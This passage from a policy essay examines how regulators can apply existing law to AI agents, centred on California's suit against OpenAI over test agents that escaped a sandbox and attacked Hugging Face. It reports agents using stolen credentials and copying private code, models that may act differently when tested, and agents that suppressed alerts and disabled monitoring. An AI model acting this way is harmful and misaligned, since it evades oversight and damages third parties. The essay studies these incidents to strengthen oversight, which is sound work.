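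Agents worsen the old problem of how to count violations because they can divide one task into thousands of steps. A person might mislead a customer in one phone call, whereas an agent might send 40 messages to do the same. Counting each step as a violation would punish a firm for how its software is built, so it makes more sense to count the people harmed or the systems entered.

The orders about future testing matter more than the fine, which would be small for OpenAI. Even the largest figure in the table, $85 million, is only about 0.04% of the Foundation's stake in the business, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI more, but an unreleased model has not earned anything yet, and it would be difficult to work out how much the tests contributed to later products.

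### What OpenAI promised in 2025

Bonta already had a safety agreement with OpenAI. As California's attorney general, he supervises charitable assets in the state and could have objected when the company sought to restructure in 2025. He agreed not to after OpenAI accepted the terms in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized".

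Under the memorandum, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A committee of the non-profit's board oversees safety in the development and deployment of models. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the business must publish a yearly report on progress towards the mission.

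The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a separate trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. But Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures, and found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors and would struggle to follow events that developed over a few days in early July.

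The memorandum also leaves gaps that matter for agents. It does not expressly require OpenAI to tell the attorney general about a safety incident. It expressly mentions halting only releases, and OpenAI had not released these agents, although the committee's wider power to demand precautions could presumably cover testing. The promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks" requires OpenAI only to try, like DeepSeek's promise to invest in reducing false answers. The memorandum has no penalty clause, and disputes go to the San Francisco court now hearing the new case.

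California's suit rests on the unfair competition and nuisance statutes instead of the memorandum. To prove that OpenAI broke the memorandum, the state might have to show what OpenAI's directors were thinking about when they made a safety decision. Comparing a public promise with what happened in the sandbox is easier, and the Unfair Competition Law also provides a penalty. The memorandum doesn't bar the suit, because both sides kept their rights in any other litigation.

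### Four premises

Regulators who apply existing law to agents, as the CMA does in its guidance and California does in its suit, rely on four premises:

1. Some firm answers for whatever an agent does.
2. The law's limits apply whichever route the agent takes to its goal.
3. The regulator learns of a breach soon enough to do something useful about it.
4. An order or penalty makes the firm change how its agents behave.

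If all four are true, agents need better enforcement but no new law.

### Who answers when agents deal with each other

OpenAI's case poses little difficulty for the first premise. The company built the agents, ran them and chose the test. Under California's AB 316, it probably could not defend itself by arguing that they had acted autonomously. Comparing agents with employees, whatever the comparison's weaknesses, leads to the same conclusion.

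Enforcing limits becomes harder when an outcome depends on several firms' agents. The DRCF has warned that errors could then spread from one agent to the next. Errors can also accumulate without spreading. Suppose a holiday booking passes through five agents, belonging to a travel site, an airline, a hotel, an insurer and a bank, and each handles 99% of its bookings correctly. If their mistakes are independent, about 95% of holidays will be booked without a mistake. With 20 such agents, the figure falls to about 82%. Each firm could then meet a 1% limit on errors while nearly one customer in five has a mistake in their booking.

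The law can still help the customer by holding the travel site responsible for the package it sold. But if her own agent assembled the holiday, she has no single seller and has to find out which of 20 firms made the mistake. The first premise is then true in theory but may be of little use to her.

An agent's actions can also fall under several regulators. The DRCF's members cover competition and consumer law, data protection, financial services and communications. An agent that reads someone's email, takes out a loan for her and signs her up for broadband could give all four a reason to act on one faulty instruction. Each has the power to deal with its own part, but someone has to decide which regulator acts first. The shared form for reporting problems with agents is a sensible start, since users can't be expected to know which regulator covers which step.

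### Goals instead of fixed rules

An engineer decides each step of an ordinary program, so a regulator can ban a particular step, as the RealPage judgment does. An agent receives a goal and finds its own steps, some of which nobody considered in advance. A rule against using the package server to reach the internet would have covered one route out of OpenAI's sandbox but left others open.

General prohibitions work better than precise orders against behaviour that regulators didn't foresee. Suppose a shop tells its refund agent to cut the cost of refunds by 10%. The agent discovers that many customers give up if it asks three times for a photograph of the product, and starts doing so. It never says anything false, and no order that the regulator wrote in advance mentions photographs. But the tactic would probably breach the British duty of professional diligence, however the agent arrived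 at it.

A regulator that settles with a firm over an agent should be wary of listing forbidden steps. It can instead limit results, such as the share of valid refunds that customers abandon, or restrict the agent's access, for example by blocking payments above £100. Both limits still work if the agent changes its method.

### Agents that work for consumers

The second premise is weaker where the agent works for the buyer. Malloch and Rust ask whether the "average consumer" test can still work when software makes the choice. A regulator can test a web page on a shopping agent, which it can't do with the average consumer. If a shop's page leads a popular agent to pick the wrong tariff in 200 of 300 tests, the regulator has better evidence of a misleading effect than it usually has for people. But the agent may read the same page correctly after an update, and a small shop can't test its site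 against every agent on the market. It would be fairer to bring such cases only over pages that a firm designed to mislead agents or left in place after learning of the problem.

Consumers' agents can also harm firms. Suppose 100,000 people ask the same assistant to get them a restaurant table on Saturday. The assistant reserves three tables for each of them and cancels two an hour before dinner, so restaurants lose 200,000 bookings. One person doing this would only be a nuisance. British consumer law protects diners but gives restaurants little protection from them, so restaurants would have to rely on their booking terms or take action against the assistant's provider. Hugging Face is in a similar position because consumer law only indirectly covers the harm it suffered.

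### Speed and irreversible harm

The attack on Hugging Face involved 17,000 actions over about two and a half days, or roughly 280 an hour. Reading them at one a minute would take a person 35 working days. California served its subpoena 71 days after OpenAI announced the incident and sued after 118 days, which is quick for a case of this size.

Whether that is soon enough depends on the harm. A shop can repay customers £40 each several months later, with interest if necessary. The OpenAI agents copied some of Hugging Face's private code, and no payment can make that code secret again. Enforcement after the event works fairly well for financial losses but badly for leaks, attacks on infrastructure or an agent that deletes a company's records. The third premise therefore holds for most of what consumer regulators do now, but not for the sort of incident that brought California to court.

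Regulators could instead test an agent before it causes harm, but good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

### Whether a firm can comply

The fourth premise is that the firm could change the agent's behaviour if it wanted to. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, complained to KQED that OpenAI was in effect admitting it did not know how to stop it happening again. If he is right, no penalty can make OpenAI produce a model that always stays within its instructions.

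The threat of a fine can still influence ordinary management decisions at the company, as it does in any other business. People there chose to continue the test on 27 June and to resume it on 7 July, when they could have waited. They also chose where to run it and whether to watch it. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors which read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

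An order should therefore focus on the conditions under which agents run. In August OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, further restricting internet access and adding monitoring. A court could turn such plans into clauses that an inspector can check, for instance by forbidding any hacking test while monitoring is off. A clause requiring OpenAI only to keep its agents under control would be much harder to enforce.

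### Action logs

Most proposals for agents try to repair the first and third premises by making it easier to tell who did what and to notice it sooner. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines action logs of the kind the DRCF suggests, as well as agent identifiers and real-time monitoring.

A log would help most in the holiday example, because the customer or a regulator could trace the first wrong entry through the chain. Storing the log costs little. An agent that handles 200 requests a day and takes 20 actions on each produces 4,000 entries a day. At two kilobytes each, that is about three gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Most of the expense comes from getting many firms to use compatible formats and paying people to read the logs.

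Privacy is a more serious objection. A full record of a personal assistant's actions would include its user's purchases, messages and medical appointments. Firms could keep detailed logs for only a few months and disclose them only in an investigation, but the logs would still attract thieves.

The log also has to be stored where neither the agents nor the repair team will destroy it. When OpenAI rebuilt the server its agents had crashed, it wiped their message board as a side effect. A regulator also has to be able to obtain the log. California's complaint about the subpoenas is that OpenAI has information and won't hand it over, a problem that better record-keeping would not fix.

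### Incident reports

Some laws already require firms to report serious AI incidents, and the OECD proposed a common reporting format in 2025 so that countries could compare cases. The weakness of California's law, SB 53, is its threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished.

A wider reporting duty could cover any case where an agent gains access to a system that its operator had no permission to use, even during a test and even if nobody is hurt. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and might have covered earlier escapes, when the state could still have asked OpenAI to stop. A 15-day deadline would be too long, since OpenAI restarted its test three days after the server crashed.

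Companies would object that regulators could receive more reports than they can handle. A reporting duty that covered every departure from instructions would include an assistant booking an aisle seat instead of a window seat. Limiting reports to unauthorised access, financial losses above a fixed sum and disabled safety controls would keep the number manageable.

A second objection is that companies would suffer for reporting incidents honestly. OpenAI told California about more than 80 incidents, and the figure is now in the complaint against it. Other laboratories may conclude that it is safer not to look too closely for incidents. Regulators in other fields have addressed this problem by treating those who report more leniently. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, and cartel members who confess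 first avoid fines. A similar rule for AI could protect a company from penalties for an incident it reported on time, while leaving it liable for the damage and for anything it had hidden.

### Proof of an agent's authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent carry a digital credential identifying the person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. The scheme would extend the systems that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

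For example, a customer might authorise her agent to spend up to £500 on a washing machine. If the agent tries to buy one for £2,000, the shop's system checks the credential and refuses. If the agent buys one for £450, the shop can later prove that she authorised the purchase. The same check would settle the argument over a shop agent that offers a £10,000 voucher when its limit is £20, provided the customer or their agent could see the limit.

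Credentials restrain an agent only if it uses its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and a system that trusted those credentials would have let the agents in. A credential also would not show whether a permitted purchase was a good one, so it would not help the customer whose agent bought the more expensive of two machines to earn a commission.

Shops would have to install the checks, and users would reveal more about themselves with each purchase. If two or three large technology companies issued most of the credentials, shops might accept only theirs, which would shut out new providers' agents. A competition regulator would therefore want the standard to be open before encouraging anyone to adopt it.

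### Emergency stops

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) recommends that people always be able to shut an agent down. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require that a person be able to interrupt those systems.

Stopping an agent limits the damage but does not prevent it, and the benefit depends on how quickly someone notices. At 280 actions an hour, the agents that entered Hugging Face would have taken about 6,700 actions if they had been stopped after a day. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and shut it down itself.

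OpenAI could presumably have stopped the test on 27 June, but its staff judged that they didn't need to. The ability to stop a test is more useful with a rule, agreed in advance, about when to use it. For example, the rule could be that any unexplained connection to the internet halts the test until someone outside the team has investigated it. This would sometimes interrupt harmless work, and researchers under pressure to finish would resent it.

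Stopping a deployed agent can also do harm. If an assistant is stopped after it has paid for a flight but before it has booked the hotel, its user has a flight and nowhere to stay. A shop that switches off its refund agent after a false alarm has to find staff to handle 200 requests that day or delay valid refunds. For such systems, it may be better to stop only the risky action, such as refusing a refund claim, and let the rest continue.

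### Agents that watch other agents

People can't check everything agents do, so Shavit and colleagues suggest using a second AI system to review the first one's reasoning and actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers already rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing or restrain them through prompts, CyberScoop reported.

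The method is fast enough to catch an attack while it is happening. For the refund agent, a second model that compared each refusal with the delivery date might find the fault on the first day. Having the second model check every action could roughly double a firm's computing bill if it is as large as the agent. A smaller model, or one that reads only refusals, would cost much less.

The main objection is that the monitor may fail in the same cases as the agent. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. Together they miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they share a model and make identical mistakes. A firm that checks an agent with a model from the same provider may be closer to the second case than it thinks, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a monitor from another developer.

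Agents may also interfere with the monitor. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone notes. A monitor therefore needs to run on a system the agents have no permission to change, and a person needs to be alerted when the monitor stops reporting. An inspector can test this without understanding either model, by switching the monitor off unannounced and timing how long the firm takes to notice.
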